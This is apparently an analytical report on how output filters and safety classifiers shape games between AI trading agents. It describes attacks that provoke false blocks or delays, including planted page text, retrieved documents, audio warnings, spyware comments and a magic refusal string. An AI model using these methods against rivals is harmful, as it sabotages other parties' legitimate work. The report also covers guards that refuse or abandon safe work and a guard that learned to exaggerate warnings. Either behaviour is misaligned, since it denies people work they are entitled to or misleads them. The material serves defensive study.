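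Hedden and Raghavan mainly dispute the claim that monoculture shuts some people out of every opportunity. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, 10 people end up without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. Using different algorithms changes who those people are, but not how many. They concede that more people are hired when the algorithms differ if each firm hires everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. This happens only because the assumption creates more jobs.

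An output filter uses this kind of threshold and has no fixed number of messages to approve. If a buyer can place an order through any of three marketplaces, each with its own filter and an independent α of 5 percent, all three will block an honest order about once in 8,000 times. If the marketplaces share a classifier that always gives the same verdict, they will all block it one time in 20. On this point, the critics' argument is stronger for filters than for jobs, though it weakens when goods are scarce. If ten buyers want the same forty tonnes of fertiliser, a false block on one usually means another gets it.

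In practice, separate filters would help less than the marketplace example suggests, because their errors coincide. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 employers using randomly chosen language models, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If each employer had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3 percent. Part of the difference is legitimate, since some applicants were a poor fit and good models should agree about them.

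Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single algorithm can pool the information that many separate ones would have used. In their hiring simulations, averaging the separate algorithms' estimates into one shared ranking worked slightly better than using the algorithms separately, and it beat an ordinary shared algorithm by a wider margin. The errors in those estimates were independent. When models share errors, pooling may not help, at least if it takes the form of a simple vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote often went against the models that were right.

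The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling concerns learning. If everybody relies on one algorithm, an option that it wrongly rejects never gets tried, so nobody discovers the mistake. They prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups that don't share information are more likely to generate the evidence that identifies the better of two options. Similarly, a record of harmless ammonium nitrate deals could help correct a filter's classifier, but that record builds up only if at least one marketplace lets the orders through. Hedden and Raghavan reply that large platforms deliberately try some lower-ranked options in order to learn. A company loses little by doing this with search results, but it would be reluctant to let through messages that its weapons classifier had flagged.

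A shared classifier makes errors easier to trace and repair. Hedden and Raghavan point out that bias is easier to find when one ranking produces every outcome than when the bias emerges from many interacting algorithms. When Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier, the improvement reached the model's users without each firm having to find and fix the same fault. But if somebody finds a wording that triggers or evades a shared classifier, that wording may work against every firm that uses it.

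## Provoking a rival's filter into blocking it

Anyone who gains when another party's message fails can benefit from wording that sets off that party's filter. Suppose the two wholesalers' agents read each other's public price pages before they quote. If a filter checks everything its agent reads, as Fable 5's classifiers do, one wholesaler could put text on its page that makes the other's quote more likely to fail. This is an induced block, a false block that another party causes on purpose. The attacker then partly controls the victim's α, which adds a move to the game.

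### What the attacker gains

In the two-seller pricing game, a wholesaler asking the top price of $500 still makes the sale whenever the rival's filter blocks its quote. If the rival's block rate is 2 percent, a wholesaler whose own quote arrives can guarantee itself an average profit of $4 a tonne, which is 2 percent of the $200 monopoly margin. Raising the rival's block rate to 20 percent increases that guaranteed average to $40 a tonne.

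The victim also gains, because an attacker that can earn $40 by asking $500 has no reason to quote below $340, which lets the victim earn $40 too whenever its quote arrives. Allowing for blocked quotes, the attacker's expected profit rises from $3.92 to $39.20 a tonne and the victim's from $3.92 to $32. The buyer is about $64 worse off, so in this market provoking a rival's filter has much the same effect as fixing prices. These figures assume that both sellers know the new block rate, but even a victim that noticed nothing and kept its old prices would earn about $13.

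If the price is fixed, both sellers can end up worse off by provoking each other's filters. Suppose the chain will pay $500 a tonne for forty tonnes, whoever supplies them, and the supplier makes $8,000 in profit. If both offers arrive, the chain picks one at random. Each filter blocks 2 percent of offers, or 20 percent if the rival provokes it. The first figure in each cell is the row seller's expected profit.

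| | Other doesn't provoke | Other provokes |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't provoke | $3,998, $3,998 | $3,264, $4,704 |
| Provokes | $4,704, $3,264 | $3,840, $3,840 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If provoking the rival's filter costs less than $576, each seller earns more by doing it, whether or not the other does, and each ends up at least $158 worse off than if neither had. The loss is small because a 20 percent block rate rarely stops both offers. If provocation raised the rate to 90 percent, both sellers would still do it, but each would earn only $760, and the chain would receive no offer 81 percent of the time.

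Partners in a joint scheme have no motive to provoke each other's filters, because each needs the others' actions to go through, but an outsider might. Suppose ten firms share deliveries, all ten must join, and each filter blocks 0.4 percent of acceptances. A haulage company that would profit from the scheme's collapse needs to attack only one member. If it raises that member's block rate above about 23 percent, the other nine do better to use their own lorries.

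An outsider can also break up a pair of firms that exchange schedules every month. If both play tit-for-tat, two blocks in a row on the same firm's schedule end their cooperation permanently. Tit-for-two-tats fails after four in a row. At a 5 percent error rate, the chance of that happening by accident in any given four months is 1 in 160,000, but an attacker can cause it deliberately. Contrite tit-for-tat recovers from an attack if the victim learns of its own blocks. The victim can't make amends while the attack lasts, but the firms are cooperating again by the second month after it stops.

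### Why the victim looks like a defector

The counterparty sees only that the victim's message is missing. In the earlier example, one missing message raised the wholesaler's suspicion of a buyer to 69 percent, and two raised it to 98 percent. If a competitor had raised this buyer's block rate to 50 percent, the correct figures would be 18 and 31 percent, but only someone who knew about the attack could calculate them.

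Longer records make the mistake worse. If a competitor raises an honest buyer's block rate to 20 percent, the buyer will almost certainly fail the sequential test described earlier. It will fail after about 31 rounds, while catching a cheat that fails 10 percent of the time takes 128. Comparing a buyer with its peers protects honest firms when an update raises everyone's α, but here it makes the honest buyer look more like a cheat, because only its messages are failing.

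The attacker also chooses when to provoke blocks. A competitor that wants to do damage provokes them on the largest orders, which are the same orders a cheat would withhold to profit from a filter's errors, so the trading partner sees the same pattern in both cases.

Proof that a block occurred does not clear the victim on its own, because an agent can deliberately trigger its own filter to escape a promise. The record would also have to show which input raised the filter's score and who wrote it. Even then, the counterparty might suspect that the victim had sought out text that would get it blocked. The attacker can also claim that the text had an ordinary purpose. A fertiliser seller, for example, has good reason to mention ammonium nitrate on its price page.

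If the counterparty retaliates, it punishes the victim for the competitor's action. The punishment doesn't deter the competitor and may have been its goal.

### How far an attacker can raise the block rate

In most of the published experiments, researchers attack a service and count how often they stop it from working. These experiments include no competitor that gains from the failure and no trading partner that has to decide whether to forgive it. The results indicate how much α can change under attack, but not whether a purchasing agent would ever try to change it.

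Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) gave an early example in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, first released in October 2024 and now mainly of historical interest. They pointed out that research on attacks had concentrated on getting harmful requests past safeguards, although an attacker could also use false positives to deny people a service. They assumed the attacker could add a short text to the template that the victim's software wraps around every request. When the attacker also knew the safeguard's internal parameters, about 30 characters could block over 97 percent of harmless requests on Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier made by Meta.

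The attack was weaker against other systems. Without access to the parameters, it caused Llama Guard 3 to block at most 87 percent of requests and GPT-4o, a general model that declines requests itself, to block under 16 percent. Texts prepared against Llama Guard 3 worked 66 percent of the time on its predecessor but less than 1 percent on GPT-4o. Newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to provoke than the original. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that its developers paid little attention to this kind of error.

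A competitor rarely has access to another firm's templates, so experiments in which the attacker only publishes something are more relevant. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, studied systems in which a language model answers questions using documents retrieved from a collection. For each question, they added one document that contained no instructions and read like ordinary reference text, but made a harmless question seem risky to answer.

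They tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on three sets of 200 questions. The attack blocked answers to between 46 and 94.5 percent of the questions that a model had previously answered. After a screening program removed documents that looked like hidden instructions, the average was still 62 percent, compared with 37 percent for the best competing attack in each setting. The count includes plain statements of being unable to answer, so not every success was a refusal on safety grounds.

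The documents also worked on models they weren't written for. Li and colleagues prepared some of them using only Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and GPT-5.2 refused to answer 83 percent of the time when given these. They attribute this to different companies using similar refusal criteria, which fits the evidence that models share errors. An attacker therefore may not need to know which model its competitor uses. However, the models themselves refused in this study. A separate output filter might examine only the finished answer, so it could react differently.

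In another case, the model itself stops a robot. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, simulated a home robot that receives a camera image, a task and a transcript of what its microphone picks up. They inserted short, ordinary safety warnings into the transcript. With no defence, the five most effective warnings made the four models tested stop the robot in 45 to 84 percent of trials.

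Two different warnings stopped the robot more often than one warning repeated, although the difference was small for one of the four models. Steinberg and Gal suggest that models treat different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency. That is sensible when the warnings come from separate people or sensors, but here one attacker supplied both. A trading agent could make the same mistake if a competitor posted similar allegations about a product on several websites.

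### Delaying the verdict

An attacker can also stop a message by preventing the filter from reaching a verdict in time. Many filters for agents are language models that write out an analysis before they decide, and the agent has to wait. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, found texts that made such a filter write a far longer analysis than usual. The texts could be on a web page, in a file or in a message from another agent, so the attacker needed no access to the victim's system.

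In tests of guards on their own, the texts made the analysis 13 to 63 times as long. Six earlier methods for slowing down language models made it at most 1.2 times as long. In the worst case with working agents, one check took 148 times as long as normal, or just over 12 minutes. A delay that long would make a buyer with ten minutes left to accept an offer miss the deadline, just as a block would.

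The figure of 148 is a maximum. In the same tests, messages between agents slowed the guard by a factor of about 8 on average, and text in the user's own instructions slowed it by a factor of 1.6. The guard's output grew by an average factor of 12 for healthcare tasks but only 1.3 for legal ones.

One test comes closer than the others to competition between agents because its four agents shared a guard. A supervisor assigned their work, and the guard checked their messages one at a time. When one agent's message contained the planted text, the guard spent more than 12 minutes on it. The other agents waited 113 to 146 seconds for their own checks, and the group completed work 23 percent more slowly. If competing firms shared such a guard, one firm could delay the others without getting any text into their messages, although its own agent would be delayed too. Giving each firm a separate queue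 would remove most of that effect.

Delay and false blocks can occur together. In a small test with a coding agent, Zhou and colleagues found that planted text also led the guard to rate harmless actions as medium or high risk, when it had rated none as high risk before.

### Cases outside the laboratory

The clearest real case of someone trying to exploit a refusal involves spyware. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, reported in June that at least one malware developer had added text about nuclear and biological weapons to a program. The text is in a code comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. A language model inspecting the file does read the comment, and may refuse to continue before it reaches the malicious part.

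The spyware's author benefits if the analyst's model refuses, so the author and analyst have opposed interests. According to the technical analysis that Schneier quotes, the trick is practical against careless systems that show the start of a file to a language model without marking it as untrusted, but conventional detection methods still work because they look for patterns in the code and don't depend on whether a model refuses to discuss weapons. There is no figure for how often the trick succeeded.

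The other case involved a test string in Anthropic's documentation that made Claude's software return a refusal every time, so that developers could check how their programs handled one. According to Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, the string worked wherever the model encountered it, including in retrieved documents and the output of other programs. If an application kept the string in its conversation history, every later request failed too, so retrying didn't help until somebody removed the string.

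The blogger Aphyr added the string to every page of a website to reduce spam produced with language models. When Aphyr asked Claude about a page, the chat paused with a notice that safety filters had flagged it. A reader had tried the same thing on other websites. Neither was competing with Claude's users in a market, but a shop could have used the method to turn away only those customers whose agents ran on one company's model.

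Frichette also writes that if a model checks customers' accounts for rule-breaking, a customer could stop the check by putting the string in its own messages.

Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, and Frichette now lists the technique as obsolete. The company could do this without weakening its safeguards because the string had no meaning of its own. Text that resembles prohibited content is harder to deal with, since a filter that learns to ignore it may also ignore content that is actually prohibited.

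### Isolating untrusted text

One defence is to keep text from outsiders separate from the agent's own instructions and tell the filter where each piece of text came from. This should help against the spyware trick, which depends on the model confusing a file's contents with its own task. It helps less when the text contains no instructions and only makes the situation look dangerous. Li and colleagues screened everything GPT-5.2 retrieved with a program that looks for hidden instructions, and the attack's success rate on one set of questions was 76.9 percent, compared with 76.3 percent without screening. Asking the model to reconsider its refusal also made almost no difference. A fake-news detector reduced the rate to 53.7 percent on that set but barely changed it on another.

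The robot experiments suggest that giving the operator a separate channel reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Inserted warnings stopped the robot in 2 to 4 percent of trials, averaged over all warnings and defences, when the operator's instructions arrived through a separate text channel and only background speech appeared in the audio transcript. The rate was 5 to 14 percent when everything came through audio.

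Telling the model to distrust the outside source also makes it miss real hazards. Steinberg and Gal tried seven sets of instructions, one of which told the model to treat all audio as unreliable. That instruction cut the average stop rate for the five most effective warnings from 68 percent to 12 percent, but the models then responded to fewer than 7 percent of genuine hazards. One model still failed to continue its task in 98 percent of trials, mostly because it kept acknowledging the warnings, although it did badly without an attack too. A filter told to ignore everything a counterparty writes would likewise miss a genuine request for explosives.

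Zhang and colleagues found the same trade-off with a separate classifier. The two defences they tested made their attack less effective, but the classifier then caught fewer than 30 percent of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10 percent of safe ones when nobody was attacking.

### Judging the action apart from its surroundings

A stricter form of isolation shows the filter only the proposed action. For the garden-centre chain, that could be a form with the product, quantity, price and delivery address. Text on a competitor's price page can't affect the filter's verdict unless the buyer's agent copies it into the form, and a form without free text leaves little room for that. None of the four attack studies tests this defence, so the case for it is theoretical.

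The drawback is that context often shows that an action is harmless, as the tests of Fokou's filter and EMBGuard suggested. Context can also reveal harm. An instruction to email a file to an address may look routine until the filter sees that the address came from a stranger's web page. Guards for agents read so much partly to catch such cases.

A filter could judge each action twice, once alone and once with everything the agent has read. If an order for forty tonnes of fertiliser passes alone but fails when judged with a competitor's page, the page caused the block. The competitor may not have meant any harm, and the page might have revealed a real danger. But the comparison would give a human reviewer something specific to examine, and give the victim better evidence than a notice of the block alone.

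### Failing open or closed

A filter that might not reach a verdict in time needs a default. It can fail open, which lets the action through, or fail closed, which blocks it. The default determines what an attacker gains by delaying the filter.

Suppose a filter has an α of 2 percent and a d of 70 percent, and an attacker can make 60 percent of checks time out, whether or not the action is permitted.

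| | Permitted actions stopped | Prohibited actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2% | 70% |
| Attack, fails closed | 61% | 88% |
| Attack, fails open | 0.8% | 28% |

Zhou and colleagues compared the two rules on ten online shopping tasks, with a limit of 30 seconds per check. The agent completed five tasks without an attack. Under attack, it completed three when the system failed closed, and the software blocked 34 of its 55 actions. When the system failed open, it completed six. In one of those six, ten checks timed out, and the agent entered payment details and placed an order that the guard had not reviewed. With only ten tasks, a difference of one or two could be chance, but the unreviewed payment is a real drawback of failing open.

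Their conclusion that the attacker wins under either rule holds for an attacker who is satisfied with any failure, but a competitor usually wants a particular one. A wholesaler trying to keep its rival's quote from arriving gains nothing from delay if the rival's system fails open, since the quote still goes out, at most 30 seconds late. Somebody trying to get a prohibited payment through gains nothing if the system fails closed. A firm can therefore use different rules for different actions, failing open for a price quote that it can withdraw and closed for a payment that it can't. An attacker that works out the rules will concentrate on the actions where the failure suits it, so the firm has to consider who would profit from the failure of each action's filter.

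If a guard can't be slowed down much, the choice rarely arises. One guard in the same study had learned to give very short verdicts, and planted text alone did little to lengthen them. Its output grew 18 times longer only when the researchers forced it to keep writing past its normal stopping point. Another option is to run a fast classifier whenever the slower guard times out, so the action still gets some check. An attacker who can cause timeouts at will would then face only the fast classifier, and α and d would be that classifier's error rates.

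## Setting the threshold and the replacement action

The company that runs a filter (the operator) chooses the filter's threshold and replacement action before any agent sends a message. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the others respond. The operator does best by working out how the agents would respond to each option before it chooses.

### Two settings of one filter

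Suppose an operator can run the same classifier at a lenient threshold, with α at 1 percent and d at 50 percent, or at a strict one, with α at 5 percent and d at 80 percent.

The strict setting deters defection better. In the earlier shipment game, the filter reversed instructions it judged improper, with a penalty of k per reversal. Releasing a shipment was the better choice if k(d − α) > (1 − α − d)(1 + q). If the partner always releases its shipment, q is 1, and k must exceed 2 under the lenient setting (0.49k > 0.98) but only 0.4 under the strict one (0.75k > 0.30).

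The lenient setting is better for the delivery scheme that needs all ten firms, because joining is an equilibrium only if α is below about 3.1 percent. Each firm averages 3.65 from trying to join when α is 1 percent, but earns 3 from its own lorries when α is 5 percent.

An operator that controls k can avoid this conflict by keeping the lenient threshold and raising the cost of a block above 2. Honest firms lose no more on average, because a 1 percent chance of losing 2 and a 5 percent chance of losing 0.4 both give an expected loss of 0.02. But a higher cost deters only agents that take it into account. If an agent makes prohibited offers by mistake, or because someone has hijacked it, the lenient filter still lets half of those offers through.

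If k is fixed at 1, the operator can apply the strict setting to a random 53 percent of messages. Then α is about 3.1 percent and d is about 66 percent, which narrowly satisfies both conditions. At 52 percent the firms would defect, and at 54 percent the delivery scheme would fail. An intermediate threshold would usually work at least as well, but some classifiers produce too few distinct scores to allow one.

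Research on intrusion detectors also supports randomizing the threshold. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) proves that, in its model, a defender loses nothing by using only threshold classifiers if it can choose among them at random. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks as a Multi-Stage Security Game* (2018) describes a related result, that a random threshold may force attackers to design less efficient attacks.

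### Why a test set can't settle the choice

Suppose the operator compares the two settings on 1,000 labelled actions, 900 permitted and 100 prohibited. The lenient filter makes 59 mistakes (9 false blocks and 50 missed blocks) and the strict one makes 65 (45 and 20), so the lenient filter does slightly better on this test.

Suppose 1,000 firms play the shipment game with k at 1. Under the lenient setting, every firm does better by holding back its shipment, so all 1,000 instructions are prohibited and the filter misses 500 of them. Under the strict setting, every firm does better by releasing its shipment, so the filter's only mistakes are 50 false blocks. The firms' average payoff is also higher under the strict setting, at 2.90 instead of 1.75.

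The filter's error rates are the same in the test and in use, but the mix of permitted and prohibited actions changes because the firms respond to the threshold. A test set has to fix that mix in advance, so it can't be used to measure this change.

The mix can also change in a way that hides the damage. Once the strict setting has ended the ten-firm scheme, nobody sends acceptances. The operator's records then contain no false blocks on acceptances, although the filter would still stop 5 percent of any that were sent.

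*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) models an attacker who knows the system, can work out the threshold, and attacks at the most damaging moment. The defender anticipates this and chooses the threshold that minimises its own loss, including losses from false alarms. The paper also considers thresholds that change over time. An operator could use the lenient setting in the week when the ten firms confirm their scheme, but an agent with a prohibited offer might wait for that week to send it.

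Agents may also change what they attempt instead of giving up. As *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) explains, a sensitive detector forces attackers to make their attacks less effective to stay hidden. Similarly, the misleading statements that get past a strict filter may be milder than those that get past a lenient one, but a count of missed blocks would not show this difference.

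All these calculations assume that the agents know the filter's setting. If the operator tightens the filter without telling anyone, agents will keep defecting until they notice that more of their actions fail.

The operator's choice can also depend on things outside the game. Anthropic started with a very broad biology classifier for Fable 5 because the alternative was to delay the model's release until its safeguards were more precise.

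### What the counterparty gets instead

The replacement action determines how much harm a false block does. The table uses the earlier example of two firms that exchange schedules every month and play tit-for-tat. It assumes the strict filter's α of 5 percent, with independent errors. It also assumes that one in five of the weaker model's schedules is unusable, that a corrected action means sending a standard schedule, and that human reviewers approve every permitted schedule before the month ends.

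| Replacement action | What the counterparty receives | Average time until cooperation ends | New opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Silence | 30 months | A firm can withhold and blame the filter |
| Refusal | A notice | 30 months, or longer if the partner accepts the excuse | A firm can trigger its own filter to get the notice |
| Weaker model's answer | A schedule, perhaps a poor one | 150 months | A rival can trigger the switch and face a weaker negotiator |
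| Corrected action | A standard schedule | Doesn't end | Trying to defect may cost nothing |
| One retry with feedback | Usually a schedule, slightly late | 600 months | The feedback also helps an agent with a prohibited message |
| Human review | A schedule, later | Doesn't end | Delay, and reviewers who approve too much |

Silence and refusals preserve cooperation only if the partner is forgiving or can verify the block. The other four options can preserve it even with a strict partner, because the partner normally still receives something usable.

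### Retries with feedback

If errors are independent, retries can also resolve the conflict between the two settings. With two retries allowed, the strict filter stops a permitted action about once in 8,000, which is rare enough for the ten-firm scheme. It still stops 51 percent of prohibited actions, about as many as the lenient filter does without retries.

Deterrence then depends on which blocks the operator penalizes. Suppose that getting a prohibited action through is worth 2 more to the agent than behaving honestly. If the operator penalizes every block, the agent has no reason to try once the penalty exceeds 0.5, but if only the third block is penalized, the penalty must exceed about 1.9.

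When errors persist, the agent needs to know what to change. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to give one of three verdicts on an agent's plan: proceed, update or refuse. An update verdict comes with an explanation, and the agent then revises the plan and resubmits it.

They tested the guard on ordinary tasks in which an attacker hid instructions in the agent's tool results. With one of the four agents tested, an existing guard in the same loop let 4 percent of attacks succeed, but the agent completed its original task less than 1 percent of the time. With the new guard, 6 percent of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62 percent of its tasks. Across these and similar tests, 93 percent of 1,885 requests for an update led to a final verdict after one revision. Trading partners would therefore receive far more of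 the legitimate work, usually after a short delay. But the attacks were fixed in advance, so the tests don't show what happens when an agent uses the feedback to get a prohibited action through.

The content of the feedback seems to matter more for finishing the task than for safety. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested a guard that predicts an action's consequences and, if they look unsafe, blocks the action and asks for a revision. When they replaced the guard's explanations with irrelevant text in one set of office-style tasks, the agent's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6 out of 100, while its task completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Being blocked was apparently enough to make the agent more cautious, even without a relevant explanation.

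Revision also takes many more tokens. In the office-style tasks, agents with this guard used 6.3 times as many as agents without it. In a second set of simulated household tasks, only one of the four models had a higher share of tasks confirmed as both successful and safe with the guard.

A more direct test of retries found almost no benefit. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) gave a computer-using agent 45 ordinary tasks, each with a harmful shortcut. In one, the user asked the agent to clear the YouTube history, and a careless agent could delete the rest of the browsing history too. When the guard blocked an action, it explained why, and the agent had up to two retries before the run ended.

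| Outcome of 45 tasks | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Completed with damage | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Stopped after retries | – | 2 (4.4%) |

The guard turned one damaging run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. These changes are too few to show whether the guard helped overall.

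The guard had looked better on a fixed test of single actions, where it classified 79.9 percent correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1 that weights the test's three labels (allowed, unrelated and unsafe) equally, it scored 0.80 overall. But an explanation can help only if the guard notices the problem, and none of the guards tested scored above 0.48 on actions from tasks with tempting shortcuts, the kind of action that mattered most in the full tasks.

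### Preventing harm and losing work

Guidance can also come before the agent acts. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2027) used records of past failures to write 15 rules for a coding agent, which loads the relevant ones for each instruction. The study is useful here because its reviewers counted both the harm prevented and the work lost, although the rules aren't an output filter because they don't intercept actions.

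They compared 300 runs with the rules to 300 without, on tasks that each contained one step designed to provoke bad behaviour. Runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0 to 26.7 percent, and fully successful runs rose from 21.7 to 35.0 percent. The reviewers then judged what the rules had changed in each of the 300 guided runs:

| Effect of the rules | No useful work lost | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|
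| Prevented abnormal behaviour | 100 | 29 |
| No effect on safety | 139 | 25 |
| Caused abnormal behaviour | 6 | 1 |

The rules therefore improved safety in 129 runs and lost useful work in 55. The paper's count of 25 "benign losses" among its adverse effects leaves out the 29 runs in which the rules both prevented harm and lost work, and the one run in which they did both kinds of damage. A separate assessment found 58 runs in which the agent refused or abandoned work it could safely have done.

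The 29 runs may be a good trade for the agent's owner. But a partner waiting for the work would see only that part of it was missing, and so couldn't tell these runs from the 25 in which the rules prevented nothing.

### Correcting the action

A guard can also replace a bad action with a better one. The recovery guard of Pandya and colleagues estimates the smallest safety margin the system would later have if the agent's action went ahead and the guard then took the best available actions to prevent harm. In a shopping task, the margin is the user's budget minus the total in the cart. If the estimate is negative, the guard substitutes its own action.

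Pandya and colleagues tested this guard on several agents in simulated driving and compared it with one that could only stop. The recovery guard got more cars safely to their destination. The stop-only guard had the fewest crashes, but it got no more cars there than the agents managed alone, because the simulation ended whenever it intervened. A guard can therefore have a low failure rate without helping agents complete their task. Similarly, a filter in a negotiation could prevent every bad deal by ending the talks.

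Adding a separately trained correction policy to the stop-only guard didn't help much. The guard checked only one step ahead, so by the time it intervened, a crash was often unavoidable. A filter that checks one message at a time could have a similar problem if it lets an agent promise goods it doesn't have and intervenes only when the delivery note is due.

When the recovery guard controlled every step, it reached the destination safely in 77.3 percent of trials, but it detected only 56 percent of the actions from which it couldn't recover. In the shopping task, it kept seven of eight carts within budget, no better than GPT-4o without special training. Eight carts are too few to tell good methods apart.

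Among trading agents, corrections that carry no penalty for the agent deter defection only if d is greater than 1 − α. Here that threshold is 95 percent, and the strict filter's d is only 80 percent. Every firm would therefore keep trying to hold back its shipment, and one attempt in five would succeed. The partner would see shipments arrive 80 percent of the time and might credit the firm for shipments that the filter had forced.

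Corrections can also put pressure on the other side. In another driving test, a simulated driver followed only urgent advice, and the guard advising it learned to stress the danger and write its instructions in capital letters. That is useful before a collision, but a guard trained to protect a buyer's budget might learn to exaggerate to a wholesaler in the same way.

### Weaker answers and human review

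A weaker model's answer keeps the conversation going, and the counterparty may not notice the change. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers couldn't readily tell whether Fable 5 or a lesser model was answering them. The difference hardly matters when the agent only has to accept, so the ten-firm scheme could survive a strict filter with this replacement. It matters more in bargaining, where the weakest models Liang and Xu tested often accepted deals that lost money for one side. A wholesaler that can trigger the buyer's filter gets a less capable opponent, which may help it more than silence would.

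Human review can correct persistent errors that retries can't, but everybody has to wait for it. If the strict filter sends what it blocks to a person, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of ten acceptances goes to review, which delays the whole scheme.

People may also approve nearly everything. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. The blog Hyrax reports that in a test by Anthropic, people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent), while the classifier stopped 937 (89 percent). The share that people stopped fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

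If reviewers caught only 13.6 percent of the prohibited actions that the strict filter referred to them, the filter and reviewers together would stop about 11 percent of prohibited actions, compared with 80 percent for the filter alone. Reviewers may be more careful when they know that a classifier has flagged an action. They may also do better judging a whole deal than each message, since Claude Code's users scrutinise plans more closely than single requests.

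The operator can reduce the reviewers' workload by referring only some cases, but if the rule is predictable, agents can work out which cases go unreviewed. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* gives the example of a security team that investigates only its most valuable systems, which leaves attackers free to target moderately valuable ones. If reviewers see only orders above $50,000, an agent can avoid review by splitting a large order into smaller ones. Reviewing a random sample of small orders as well would make splitting riskier.
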